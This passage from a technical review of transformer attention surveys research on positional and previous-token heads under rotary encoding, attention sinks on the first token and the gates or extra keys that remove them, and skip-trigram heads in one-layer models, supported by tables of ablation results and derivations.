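| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 | 1 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.912 | 0.999 |
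| Qwen2.5-7B, 6.15 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.898 | 0.919 |

Most slash-dominant heads keep at least half their weight on the same distance when the text is random. Many give that distance more weight than they do in real text, probably because matches between real tokens draw some of the weight away. The test shows that the trained parameters produce the pattern without help from meaningful text. It doesn't show whether other parameters in the same architecture would do so, and therefore doesn't establish Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture.

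In each model, the average rank-one share of the slash-dominant heads exceeds 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, while the average over all heads is lower. The lengths of the queries and keys also vary little. If only the queries or only the keys are nearly constant, the score does not depend on distance alone. In head 13 of Qwen's layer 13, for example, about 30% of the keys' squared length lies outside their main direction, so a token's content could still change its score. The size of this effect depends on whether the variation lies in directions that affect the keys' dot products with the queries.

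A compression test suggests that much of the variation does not matter. Cheng and colleagues took query and key matrices that relied on only a few directions and removed the least used ones. In Qwen2.5, this removed 6.5% of the query and key parameters, and the average score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, went from 37.80 to 37.84. In Llama3, removing 5.9% lowered the average from 38.60 to 38.00.

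*TriAttention* (2026) found similar regularity in many more heads. In about 90% of the heads of Qwen3-8B, the length of the average vector was more than 95% of the vectors' average length, so the vectors point in nearly the same direction. This held for mathematics, code and chat. *TriAttention* used each head's average query and key to predict attention scores from distance alone. In three models from the Qwen and Llama families, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged above 0.5.

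Near-constant queries and keys are therefore not enough to make a head sharply positional. The sparsity of the weights depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which a correlation does not measure. A correlation of 0.5 also accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the scores, so content could account for much of the rest.

### Where constant queries and keys come from

The token vectors that enter these heads vary widely, and neither $W_Q$ nor $W_K$ is close to rank one. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at how the vectors and matrices combine. They analyzed only the first layer, where the token vectors are the embeddings, and found two causes.

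In Gemma and Llama3, the embeddings lie roughly on a cone, so they all make a similar angle with one axis and share a component along it. The query and key matrices of slash-dominant heads amplify that component much more than the others. The resulting queries and keys have a large shared part and small differences between tokens. The effect is strong in Gemma and more moderate in Llama3.

In Qwen2.5 the cause is a large bias in the queries and keys. Head 6 in the first layer is the clearest case. Its keys have a rank-one share of 0.999 with the bias, but without it the largest component of a token's key holds on average only 17% of the key's squared length.

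In GPT-2, the key's bias cancels in the softmax. Rotary encoding rotates the bias along with the rest of the key, so its dot product with a query depends on the distance between them. The bias can therefore produce a positional head by itself.

Many slash-dominant heads are in later layers, where the token vectors also contain the output of earlier heads and feed-forward layers. The queries and keys of these heads also vary little, but the first-layer analysis does not explain why.

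### Which frequencies matter

Cheng and colleagues divided the pairs into fast, medium and slow groups and left some pairs unrotated in one group at a time. In models with 64 pairs, they chose six from each group. If the queries and keys are constant, an unrotated pair adds the same amount to every score and so has no effect on the weights. The table shows the average weight on the previous token.

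| Model, layer and head | Original | Without six fast pairs | Without six medium pairs | Without six slow pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama3-8B, 0.2 | 0.560 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Llama3-8B, 14.26 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 | 0.655 | 0.120 | 0.558 | 0.647 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 21.15 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |

They conclude that fast and medium pairs dominate. In these heads, however, the fast pairs matter far more because their wavelengths are shorter. In Qwen2.5, the frequency formula gives wavelengths of 6 to about 470 tokens for the fast group and about 580 to 44,000 for the medium group. A medium pair barely turns from one token to the next, so it cannot distinguish the previous token from its neighbours, but it can lower the scores of tokens hundreds or thousands of positions away.

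Some of the Gemma results do not fit this explanation. Removing pairs from any of the three groups lowers the weight that head 13 in layer 19 gives to the previous token from 0.364 to 0.282, and a difference between frequencies cannot account for equal drops.

Barbero and colleagues link the fastest pairs to positional heads and the slow ones to content. They averaged the lengths of Gemma 7B's query and key pairs over ten Shakespeare quotations, since the product of these lengths is the most a pair can contribute to a dot product. In most heads, the slow pairs were longest. Two first-layer heads stood out for using fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token, and head 8 attends to the previous one. Cheng and colleagues found that the strongest first-layer heads in Gemma for these two distances are 4 and 7, so the two groups probably found the same heads and numbered them differently.

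Slow pairs suit comparing content because their rotation hardly changes the match between a query and a key, even thousands of tokens apart. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses this property to select tokens with slow pairs alone in heads that retrieve related text from far away. The two accounts therefore agree about positional heads, and the slow pairs that are prominent in Gemma overall mostly serve other purposes.

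A head can also use both position and content. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text token. Barbero and colleagues found that the head uses fast pairs to check the position, and they suspect that a band of slow pairs directs it to the start-of-text token.

They also trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch with some pairs left unrotated and compared their perplexity.

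| Rotated pairs | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, instruction data |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Only the fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Leaving the slowest quarter unrotated helped slightly, as one would expect if those pairs carry content. It is more surprising that losing the fastest quarter did little harm, because the fastest remaining pair turns by only about 0.1 radians per token and separates neighbouring tokens about 90 times less than the fastest pair normally does. Either sharp previous-token heads matter less for perplexity than their prominence suggests, or a model trained without fast pairs learns another way to provide the same information.

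### Repeated peaks at long distances

Cheng and colleagues also looked for heads that attend to fixed distances of 500 to 5,000 tokens. They lowered the threshold to 0.001, about five times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly over 5,000 tokens, and found such heads in Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The largest average weight they list is only 0.0075, for a head in Qwen's layer 6 that attends 2,294 tokens back. That head's average rises to 0.023 on random tokens.

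The distant lines may be copies of the nearby one, appearing where several waves nearly realign. Head 0 in Qwen's layer 24 is slash-dominant at distance 1 and passes the lower threshold at 881, 1,415 and 2,295. These distances are 880, 1,414 and 2,294 tokens beyond the main peak, and 2,294 is the sum of 880 and 1,414. Waves that nearly realign after 880 tokens and also after 1,414 should come close to realigning after 2,294.

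*WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in general form and calls the copies "ghost" sub-diagonals. It proves that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many distances score within any chosen margin of the highest score. Slower pairs can push the copies further away, but no fixed set of frequencies can prevent them in texts of unlimited length.

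Their method, WavePrune, removes each pair's contribution to the score beyond its first full turn. The fastest pair then affects only the nearest 6 tokens, while slower pairs still affect tokens far back. In the earlier example with three waves, the previous token scored 30 and the token 26 back scored 29.9. All three waves complete a turn within 26 tokens, so WavePrune would reduce the 29.9 to zero.

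The method removed the extra diagonals in a previous-token head in Qwen3-8B's first layer. Without retraining, it raised Qwen3-8B's average on the long-text benchmark HELMET from 35.7 to 40.0, and three other models gained 0.5 to 1.2 points. Llama3.1-8B's average fell from 38.2 to 35.2. Du and colleagues also varied the cutoff on Qwen3-8B and got the best results at slightly less than one turn. Much shorter cutoffs hurt performance badly.

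These gains cannot all come from positional heads, because the method changes every head. Fast pairs also disturb content matching at long range, because they raise or lower a score depending on the exact distance. Du and colleagues studied the two effects separately by training small models on texts of 2,048 tokens and testing them on 4,096. In one task, each number depended only on the four before it. At 4,096 tokens, the standard model kept 76.7% of its attention to nearby tokens, and the modified one kept 82.8%. In the other task, the model had to recall a number hidden in a long passage, and the modified heads attended to it more consistently. One turn per frequency is therefore often enough, but the result for Llama3.1 shows that some trained models rely on later turns.

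*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) derives a related limit from numerical precision. In this analysis, a head can look back exactly $k$ tokens only if the target's score is far enough above all others that the other tokens' weights round to zero. Standard rotary encoding can guarantee this only up to some length.

Models were also trained to classify strings, using rotary encoding with seven different bases. Checking whether a string ends with "a" requires only the last symbol, and on this task models with rotary encoding handled longer strings than models without positional encoding for six of the seven bases. For every base, they did worse than models without positional encoding at checking whether a string starts with "a" or contains "ab" anywhere. The bias towards nearby tokens that helps a positional head can therefore interfere with finding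 something at an arbitrary distance.

### A proof that training can produce a previous-token head

Cheng and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces a slash-dominant head in a simplified model with two attention layers of one head each. A prompt lists several inputs, each followed by its label, and ends with a new input whose label the model must predict. The same linear function generates all the labels. Because inputs and labels are separate tokens, the first head must copy each input forward one position, to its label's token. The second head can then attend to a label whose input matches the new one.

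The proof makes strong assumptions:

- All token vectors share one component, which puts them on a cone. The first head's queries and keys read only this component.
- The cosines for the shared component, added with equal amplitudes, form a pulse. Their sum is high at distance zero and almost constant at every other distance up to the prompt length $N$.
- The pairs that hold content turn extremely slowly, by an angle of order $1/N^2$ per token or less.
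- Training changes only the query matrices, first in the first layer and then in the second. The other matrices stay fixed.

Under these conditions, the first head learns to put all but a fraction of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its attention weight on the previous token. If there are $K$ possible inputs, the number of training steps grows at most in proportion to $KN \ln N$. The second head then learns to match inputs, and the prediction error becomes small. If the label came $r$ tokens after its input instead of one, then by the same argument a head would learn to attend $r$ tokens back.

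The theorem shows that these conditions are sufficient, but the first head has no access to content, so it can learn to use only position. The theorem does not explain why a head in a real model, which could also learn to match tokens, becomes positional. The assumed pulse is also far from the sum of a full set of standard frequencies, which with equal amplitudes falls by only 3% one token from the peak. Cheng and colleagues checked this assumption by summing only the frequencies most active in slash-dominant heads, and found a shape closer to a pulse. Because the peaks repeat, no fixed set of frequencies can satisfy the assumption for every prompt length.

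### Constant or slowly changing queries

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, derive diagonal patterns from a weaker condition. Queries and keys may vary across a text as long as they change little from one token to the next. Leaving out the divisor and writing $R_{j-i}$ for all the rotations together, the score is $q_i^T R_{j-i} k_j$. Moving both tokens forward by one leaves the rotation unchanged, so the score changes by

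$$(q_{i+1}-q_i)^T R_{j-i}\,k_{j+1} + q_i^T R_{j-i}\,(k_{j+1}-k_j)$$

Moving the query and the key forward by one position each leaves the relative rotation between them unchanged. Suppose that, before rotation, neighbouring queries and neighbouring keys differ by at most $\varepsilon$, no query is longer than $Q$, and no key is longer than $K$. Because rotations preserve length, the move changes the score by at most $\varepsilon(Q+K)$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, scores are therefore nearly constant along each diagonal over short stretches of text.

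The two accounts agree when queries and keys are constant, which is the special case $\varepsilon = 0$. When they change slowly, small differences can add up over a long text, and a diagonal line may fade or move. The bound also does not determine which diagonal has the highest score. That still depends on the lengths and angles in the sum of cosines, or on similarity between nearby queries and keys.

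In practice, queries often change more than the bound allows for. Yang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity between neighbouring queries of about 0.80 in Llama-3.1 and 0.86 in Qwen2.5. At a similarity of 0.86, two vectors of equal length still differ by about half that length. The bound is much more informative for heads like their main example in Qwen2.5, where the similarity was 0.99 for queries and 0.96 for keys.

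Unlike the other accounts, they argue that a diagonal does not require fast pairs. In one example from Qwen2.5, a single pair with a wavelength of over two million tokens dominated the keys, yet the pattern had a clear diagonal. When they moved the large key values to faster pairs, several parallel diagonals appeared, with a spacing that matched the new wavelength. But a wave that slow gives neighbouring tokens almost the same score, so smaller contributions from faster pairs, or content that drifts along the text, must determine the position of the original diagonal.

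Yang and colleagues partly separated these influences by testing one head with a strong diagonal. When they switched rotation off, the diagonal became rough and broken, and vertical streaks appeared. Constant queries and keys would have given even weights, so this head also uses some similarity between nearby tokens. When they turned rotation back on and exchanged queries between different positions in the text, the diagonal remained, but scattered peaks appeared around it. The average similarity between neighbouring queries fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, which suggests that even queries from different parts of the text were nearly alike.

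Random tokens provide another test of whether a head's queries and keys are constant or change slowly. In the first layer, a query before rotation depends only on the current token, so neighbouring queries in random text can be similar only if the head gives nearly all tokens the same query. Head 7 in Gemma's first layer gave the previous token 99.9% of its weight on such text, which suggests that its queries and keys are constant. The test is weaker in later layers, where earlier attention can make neighbouring tokens' vectors similar even in random text. Swapping queries between distant positions would be more informative there, because the line should remain if the queries are constant and break up if they have drifted far apart.

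## Attention to the first token

When Cheng and colleagues searched for diagonal patterns, they left out the first four positions because these attract so much weight, most of it on the first token. In many heads, nearly every query gives this token most of its weight, whatever the token is and however far back it lies. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named the pattern an attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), while trying to run models on endless text by keeping only recent tokens in memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of memory, and that keeping just four of them brought it back down.

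Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. A head that spread its attention evenly over the available tokens would average only 0.07 in a text of 64 tokens. In Llama3-8B, 99% of heads exceeded the threshold, as did 77% in GPT2-XL and some even in a model with 14 million parameters. The pattern depends little on the text's meaning, since 91% of Llama3-8B's heads still exceeded the threshold on random tokens.

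A head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token is very sparse as measured by entropy. But the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so attending to it gives the head no information about the rest of the text.

### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

The weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is useful to the current one. A head can still output almost nothing if it puts its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. If the first token gets a weight of $a$, the length of the head's averaged value is at most

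$$a\,\|v_1\| + (1-a)\max_{j>1}\|v_j\|$$

With $a = 0.95$ and a first value one tenth as long as the longest of the others, this is at most 0.145 times the length of that longest value. In Llama3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's values are much shorter than average. Averaging the values evenly would also shrink unrelated values, but it would keep whatever they have in common.

Some heads are active only on certain inputs and otherwise attend to the first token. The Gemma head that attends to a preceding apostrophe attends to the start-of-text token when there is no such apostrophe. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, describes a Llama 2-7B head that has varied attention patterns on code but concentrates its attention on the first token on Wikipedia text.

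### How GPT-2 gives the first key a high score

The bias $b_Q$ in GPT-2's queries contributes the term

$$\frac{b_Q^T W_K x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

to the score of token $j$. This term is the same for every query. In the first layer it helps produce the preference for recent tokens that Kamoda and colleagues found, but deeper in the model it favours the first position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how this happens in the 124-million-parameter version.

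The process starts in the first layer, where the feed-forward network $F$ adds its output to the first position vector $p_1$, giving a position signal of roughly $p_1 + F(p_1)$. Three of the signal's 768 entries are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found extreme values in the same three entries, two layers before the sharpest rise in attention to the first token.

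The key matrices of later layers then turn this signal into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured the alignment as a cosine similarity for each head in layers 4 to 11 of 12. They present it as a distribution, without an average: the values cluster at high positive numbers for the first position and are negative for the others. (A cosine above 0.99 that they also report measures something else, how well $p_1 + F(p_1)$ approximates the position signal that the feed-forward part really adds.)

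To test the mechanism, they changed parts of the model and measured the average attention weight on the first token in 300 texts, each cut to 40 tokens. They counted only queries from the second half of each text, where uniform attention would give the first token an average weight of about 0.034.

| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on first token |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
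| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the transformed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the untransformed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Remove the three entries' effect on the keys | 0.367 |
| Remove three random entries' effect on the keys | 0.563 |

The difference between the two swaps is the best evidence that later layers respond to the transformed signal. Which token comes first hardly matters. But the query bias accounts for only about half of the attention weight, so other mechanisms must also direct the heads' attention to this position.

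### The same result without position vectors

Models with rotary encoding add no position vectors, and many have no query bias. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how Llama and Qwen models manage without them. Because the first token attends only to itself, the attention layer's output at that position is

$$\sum_h W_O^h W_V^h x_1$$

which is a fixed linear function of the token's normalised vector. In the early layers, this function steers almost any token towards one particular direction. A feed-forward layer greatly amplifies vectors that point that way and so produces a few extreme entries. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary developed such entries when placed first, but rarely did so in later positions.

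Layer normalisation then divides the vector by its length, which comes mostly from the extreme entries. The other entries shrink to almost nothing, so the result is nearly the same vector for every text. A head can therefore learn queries that match the resulting key. Gu and colleagues found that this key is short in Llama3-8B, so its high score comes from the small angle between it and the queries.

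When a text repeats one token, attention in a rotary model averages identical values. Every position then gets the same vector whatever the weights are, and nothing marks the first one. As expected, the share of heads in Llama3-8B that favoured the first token fell from 99% to zero on such text. In GPT2-XL, which has position vectors, it was still 62%. A positional kernel measured on identical tokens will therefore miss attention to the first token in the later layers of a rotary model.

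Full stops and newlines sometimes attract weight too. According to Sun and colleagues, these tokens attend mostly to themselves in early layers, so they are much like a first token, which can attend only to itself.

The extreme entries are not essential to this pattern, however. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with an extra normalisation step after each layer's calculation, the largest entry fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with the pattern barely changed (46.0% and 44.7%). Reducing head size had a much larger effect. Cutting queries and keys from 128 numbers to 8 lowered the share to 4.1%, perhaps because such short vectors make it hard to keep the first key distinct from the rest.

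### When the pattern appears

In Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues saw attention begin to concentrate on the first token between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 out of 20,000, and the pattern then grew stronger. A lower learning rate delayed it, and it disappeared when they trained on much less data. In the larger models of Sun and colleagues, increasing the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised the share of heads with this pattern from 46.0% to 63.3%.

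The heavy attention weight usually falls on the first token, but it can fall on a later one. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, 14.1% of heads favoured the second token and only 2.0% the first. When they put one fixed token in the second or third position of every text, the weight fell on that token instead.

### What removes it

One remedy gives each head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. In the small models of Gu and colleagues, this reduced the share of heads that favoured the first token from 18.2% to zero without making predictions worse. The unused weight moved to the extra key, which 73.3% of heads now favoured. When they instead fixed the value vector at something other than zero and increased its length, the heads stopped favouring the extra key and partly returned to the first token. This is strong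 evidence that heads use the first position because its value has little effect.

A version that uses fewer resources adds an extra term to the softmax denominator, as in Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting model. The term's score $b$ is a single learned number for each head. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a term in every head of the two open models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model that uses one.

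This term reduces first-token attention less completely than the extra key does. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found first-token attention in gpt-oss-20b, mainly in the middle layers. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the same term absorbed a lot of weight in some heads, while others still attended to the first token. MiniMax left it out of the final design. The difference may be because the score of an extra key depends on the query, while $b$ is the same for every query. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* instead suggests that the term fails because it has no value vector with which to add a constant to the output. That seems less likely, because Gu and colleagues' extra key had a value of zero and still worked. The models also differ greatly in size, so this comparison is not conclusive.

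Gates remove the attention to the first token without providing another place for the weight. A gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector, so the head can attend anywhere and still contribute almost nothing. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of gate in 15-billion-parameter models.

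| Gate | Average weight on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate numbers for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared between heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Applied to the values before averaging | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| The same for every token | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

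Attention to the first token becomes nearly unnecessary only with a gate that can close a single head for a single query. A gate on the values depends on the attended token rather than the query, and a gate that cannot go below 0.5 never closes. All the gates improve perplexity, though, even those that leave attention to the first token in place, so the improvement must come partly from something else. Qiu and colleagues point to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between the value and output matrices.

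Sun and colleagues confirmed the main result in their own models, where adding a gate to each head reduced the share of heads with the first-token pattern from 46.0% to 6.4% and left perplexity unchanged at 10.1. A language model can therefore do without first-token attention if it has another way to turn off a head, even though removing the first tokens from an already trained model's context severely harms its performance.

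### Competing explanations

The gate results fit the view that attending to the first token is a head's resting state. Other views treat it as a by-product of the softmax or as a way to prevent over-mixing. These views overlap, because an inactive head needs a token to attend to only if its weights have to sum to one, as the softmax requires.

Gu and colleagues tested the role of the sum by replacing the exponential in the softmax with a sigmoid. When they divided by the total, 30.2% of heads favoured the first token, compared with 0.4% when they didn't. In models with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention without division lowered the share from 45.1% to 2.5% but slightly raised the loss, from 3.07 to 3.10.

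Ran-Milo proves that a softmax head must attend to the first token to solve one task accurately. The head must output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The first token has no content. If the head gives some of its weight to other ordinary tokens at an ordinary position, the value matrix has to erase their content to keep the output near zero, and the head then can't output that content at the trigger. The weight on the first token must therefore approach 1 at every ordinary position as the error goes to zero. ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, solves the task exactly with no weight on the first token.

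The proof requires only that the weights sum to at least some positive constant and that adding a token never increases another token's weight. Entmax meets both conditions, so it still needs a token to absorb unused attention, even though it can assign weights of exactly zero. The result is much weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees the pattern only in at least one layer and at one position. How often real heads face a task like this has to be determined empirically.

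*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports first-token attention that grows stronger with depth in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. This complicates the softmax explanation because the model has no softmax. Ran-Milo cites earlier work that found no such pattern in Mamba models. The disagreement may be due to measurement, because these models have no attention weights and researchers have to reconstruct an equivalent from the model's internal updates.

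According to the over-mixing account, which Ran-Milo considers complementary, attention to the first token protects the whole model. Every attention layer averages vectors, so after many layers the tokens could become too similar. Putting weight on the first token's nearly empty value limits this mixing. Gates don't help distinguish this account from the resting-state account, because a closed gate also stops mixing. Text length might, because longer texts give a head more tokens to mix. Sun and colleagues found that training length had almost no effect. The share of heads attending strongly to the first token was 42.1% with training texts of up to 256 tokens, 46.3% with 1,024 and 46.0% with 4,096.

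When they trained only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the share fell to 13.0%. They conclude that the first token mainly helps heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. The drop counts against over-mixing as the main cause. It also fits poorly with the resting-state view, since a head can have nothing to fetch even in a long text.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* mentions another interpretation, in which the model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. The causal mask prevents the first token from storing information about the text that follows, but this interpretation remains possible for full stops and other later sinks.

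### Counting sparse heads

First-token attention can badly distort a count of sparse heads. If a head gives the first token a weight of $a$, its entropy splits into two parts:

$$H = \big[-a\ln a - (1-a)\ln(1-a)\big] + (1-a)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

$H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to one. In one layer of Qiu and colleagues' ungated model, the first token received 83% of the weight on average. A head that puts 83% of its weight on the first of 4,096 tokens and spreads the rest evenly has 6.5 effective positions, or 4,095 if the first token is excluded.

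Including the first token can also make a head look less sparse, but only slightly. For a given $H_{\text{rest}}$, $H$ is at most $\ln(1 + e^{H_{\text{rest}}})$, so leaving out the first token can lower the effective number by at most 1. For example, a head that divides its weight equally between the first and the previous token goes from 2 to 1. Excluding the first token can therefore remove many heads from a list of sparse heads but add hardly any. Some of the heads that Merrill and colleagues found attending to about one position may always attend to the first.

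When $a$ is close to 1, the rescaled weights left after excluding the first token describe only a small part of the head's attention. How much that part matters depends on the values. In the earlier example, with 95% of the weight on a value one tenth as long as the others, the remaining 5% could still supply a third of the output. Elhage and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of its value vector in their displays, which accounts for these differences in length and also shrinks the first token's share.

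## Skip-trigram heads in one-layer models

A sparse head can also attend to particular words wherever they appear in a text. In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, the parameters show which words these are and how they change the prediction. Elhage and colleagues used the parameters of their one-layer models to find that most heads handle patterns of the form "A ... B C". If token A has appeared anywhere earlier and the current token is B, the head changes the probability that C comes next. They call this a skip-trigram because it links three tokens and skips whatever lies between A and B.

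### Expanding the model into tables

A one-layer model turns each token into a vector, adds the outputs of the heads and converts the sum into logits. Write $z_i$ for the token at position $i$ as a list with a 1 at its vocabulary entry and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying out gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, z_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, z_j$$

The first term is the direct path, a table of which tokens tend to follow each token. In a one-layer model, it only has to supply what the heads leave out, and it often contains token pairs that no general rule of grammar predicts.

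Each other term belongs to one head $h$. The weight $A^h_{ij}$ comes from the scores in the QK circuit, and the matrices after it form the OV circuit. Apart from layer normalisation, the expansion is exact for these models, because they add position vectors only when they form queries and keys.

We can read off a skip-trigram by starting with an earlier token A. The QK table shows which current tokens B give A a high score, and the OV table shows which next tokens C become more likely when B attends to A. In one example, "K" attends to "Israel", which makes "nes" more likely, the next piece of "Knesset", Israel's parliament.

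A large entry in the QK table does not always mean a large attention weight. Adding 5 to every score for the query "K" would leave its attention weights unchanged but would move its entries up any list of the largest ones. Elhage and colleagues don't know of a clearly right way to put different queries on one scale.

### Why the weights are sparse

In a skip-trigram head, only a few vocabulary entries score highly for a given current token, and most texts contain few of them or none. If "Israel" scores 9 higher than each of 999 other tokens when the current token is "K", it gets 89% of the attention weight. The positional part of the score hardly varies, so this is true whether "Israel" is 10 or 800 tokens back.

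If "Israel" occurs three times, the total rises only to 96%, so the repetition adds little to the logit of "nes". As with duplicate-token heads, the number of occurrences matters much more when the gap is smaller.

In a text without "Israel", the same query may spread its weight widely or put it on a token with a small value vector, such as the first token. A skip-trigram head is therefore sparse for only some queries, whereas a strong previous-token head is sparse for nearly all.

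### What the tables contain

Most heads use much of their capacity for copying. Attending to a token raises the probability of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. The QK circuit limits this copying by giving high attention scores only to tokens that could plausibly follow the current one.

The boost to similar tokens is partly unavoidable because a head's values have only 64 dimensions to represent 50,000 tokens. If the head represented tokens by random directions in this space, the boost or reduction to a typical unrelated token would be about an eighth as large as the copied token's boost, and the largest among the 50,000 would be about half as large. Training can reduce the harm by giving similar directions to interchangeable tokens.

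Some copying compensates for the way models split text into tokens. The tokenizer usually attaches a space to the start of a word, so " Ralph" is one token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark there is no space, and the name is split into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in these cases. They attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". This looks like continuing an earlier sequence, which normally takes two layers, but one layer is enough here because the single token " Ralph" contains the whole name.

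Other skip-trigrams come from code and markup. In LaTeX, a head at the backslash that opens a command can attend to an earlier "lambda" and make "lambda" more likely as the next token. In HTML, a head at an ampersand can do the same with "nbsp", the code for a non-breaking space. The tokenizer merges runs of spaces, so a single token can indicate how far a line of code is indented.

### Testing for copying with eigenvalues

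Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the OV circuit to measure copying without reading billions of entries. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the circuit maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is the multiplier. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to the combination raises its own logits. The combination might be different spellings of one word, or a contrast such as plural words against singular ones.

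A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex numbers. In 10 of the 12 heads of the one-layer model, the eigenvalues were strongly biased towards positive numbers. Calculating them takes little compute, even though the table is large. The table has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and multiplying its factors in a different order gives a 64-by-64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues.

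Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that every token raises itself. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV circuit

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

where each column gives the effect of attending to one token. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the circuit passes the test. But the first column shows that attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 3.

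The sum of the eigenvalues of the OV circuit's matrix equals the sum of its diagonal entries, which give each token's effect on itself. A positive sum therefore shows that the circuit copies on average over the vocabulary. That average weights all tokens equally, including those the head never attends to, so the test measures what the OV circuit would do rather than how often the head copies in real text.

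Elhage and colleagues also examined the diagonals and considered how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These checks and a reading of the largest entries gave similar results, so "10 of 12" is a reasonable rough count of copying heads. What counts as copying is less clear in slightly larger models, where they often saw heads carry over the gender, number or tense of nearby words instead of the words themselves.

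### Why "keep ... in mind" also raises "keep ... in bay"

In a skip-trigram "A ... B C", a head attends from the current token B to an earlier token A and changes the probability that C comes next. Its effect on C is the attention weight on A multiplied by A's OV effect on C. The weight depends on A and B, and the OV effect depends on A and C, but neither factor depends on both B and C. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the consequence with "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". A head that makes both phrases more likely also makes "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely.

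Suppose that attending fully to "keep" raises "mind" and "bay" by 3 each. If "in" gives "keep" a weight of 0.9 and "at" gives it 0.8, the head changes the logits as follows:

| Text so far | Change for "mind" | Change for "bay" |
|---|---:|---:|
| keep ... in | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| keep ... at | +2.4 | +2.4 |

Whatever the numbers are, one head that works by attending to "keep" cannot raise only "mind" in the first row and only "bay" in the second. Both rows contain the same two OV effects, multiplied by that row's attention weight, so the ratio between the columns is the same in both rows.

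The direct path can hide much of the error. Suppose the rest of the model assigns "mind" a probability of 1% and "bay" 0.02% after "in". Adding 2.7 to both logits raises these to about 13% and 0.26%. "Mind" is still 50 times as likely as "bay", and the large improvement for "mind" may well outweigh the small loss of probability to "bay".

Elhage and colleagues call such errors bugs and found them often in the tables. They did not measure how much these errors worsen the model's predictions, or whether they persist in larger models. A second head would remove this error, because "in" could attend to "keep" through a head that raises the probability of "mind", and "at" could attend to it through another that raises the probability of "bay".

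*A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes another remedy, a form of attention that scores three tokens together instead of two. This would let one head distinguish more contexts. Using several ordinary heads in a layer is also a solution, since the limit applies only to a single head.

### Is the model a set of skip-trigrams?

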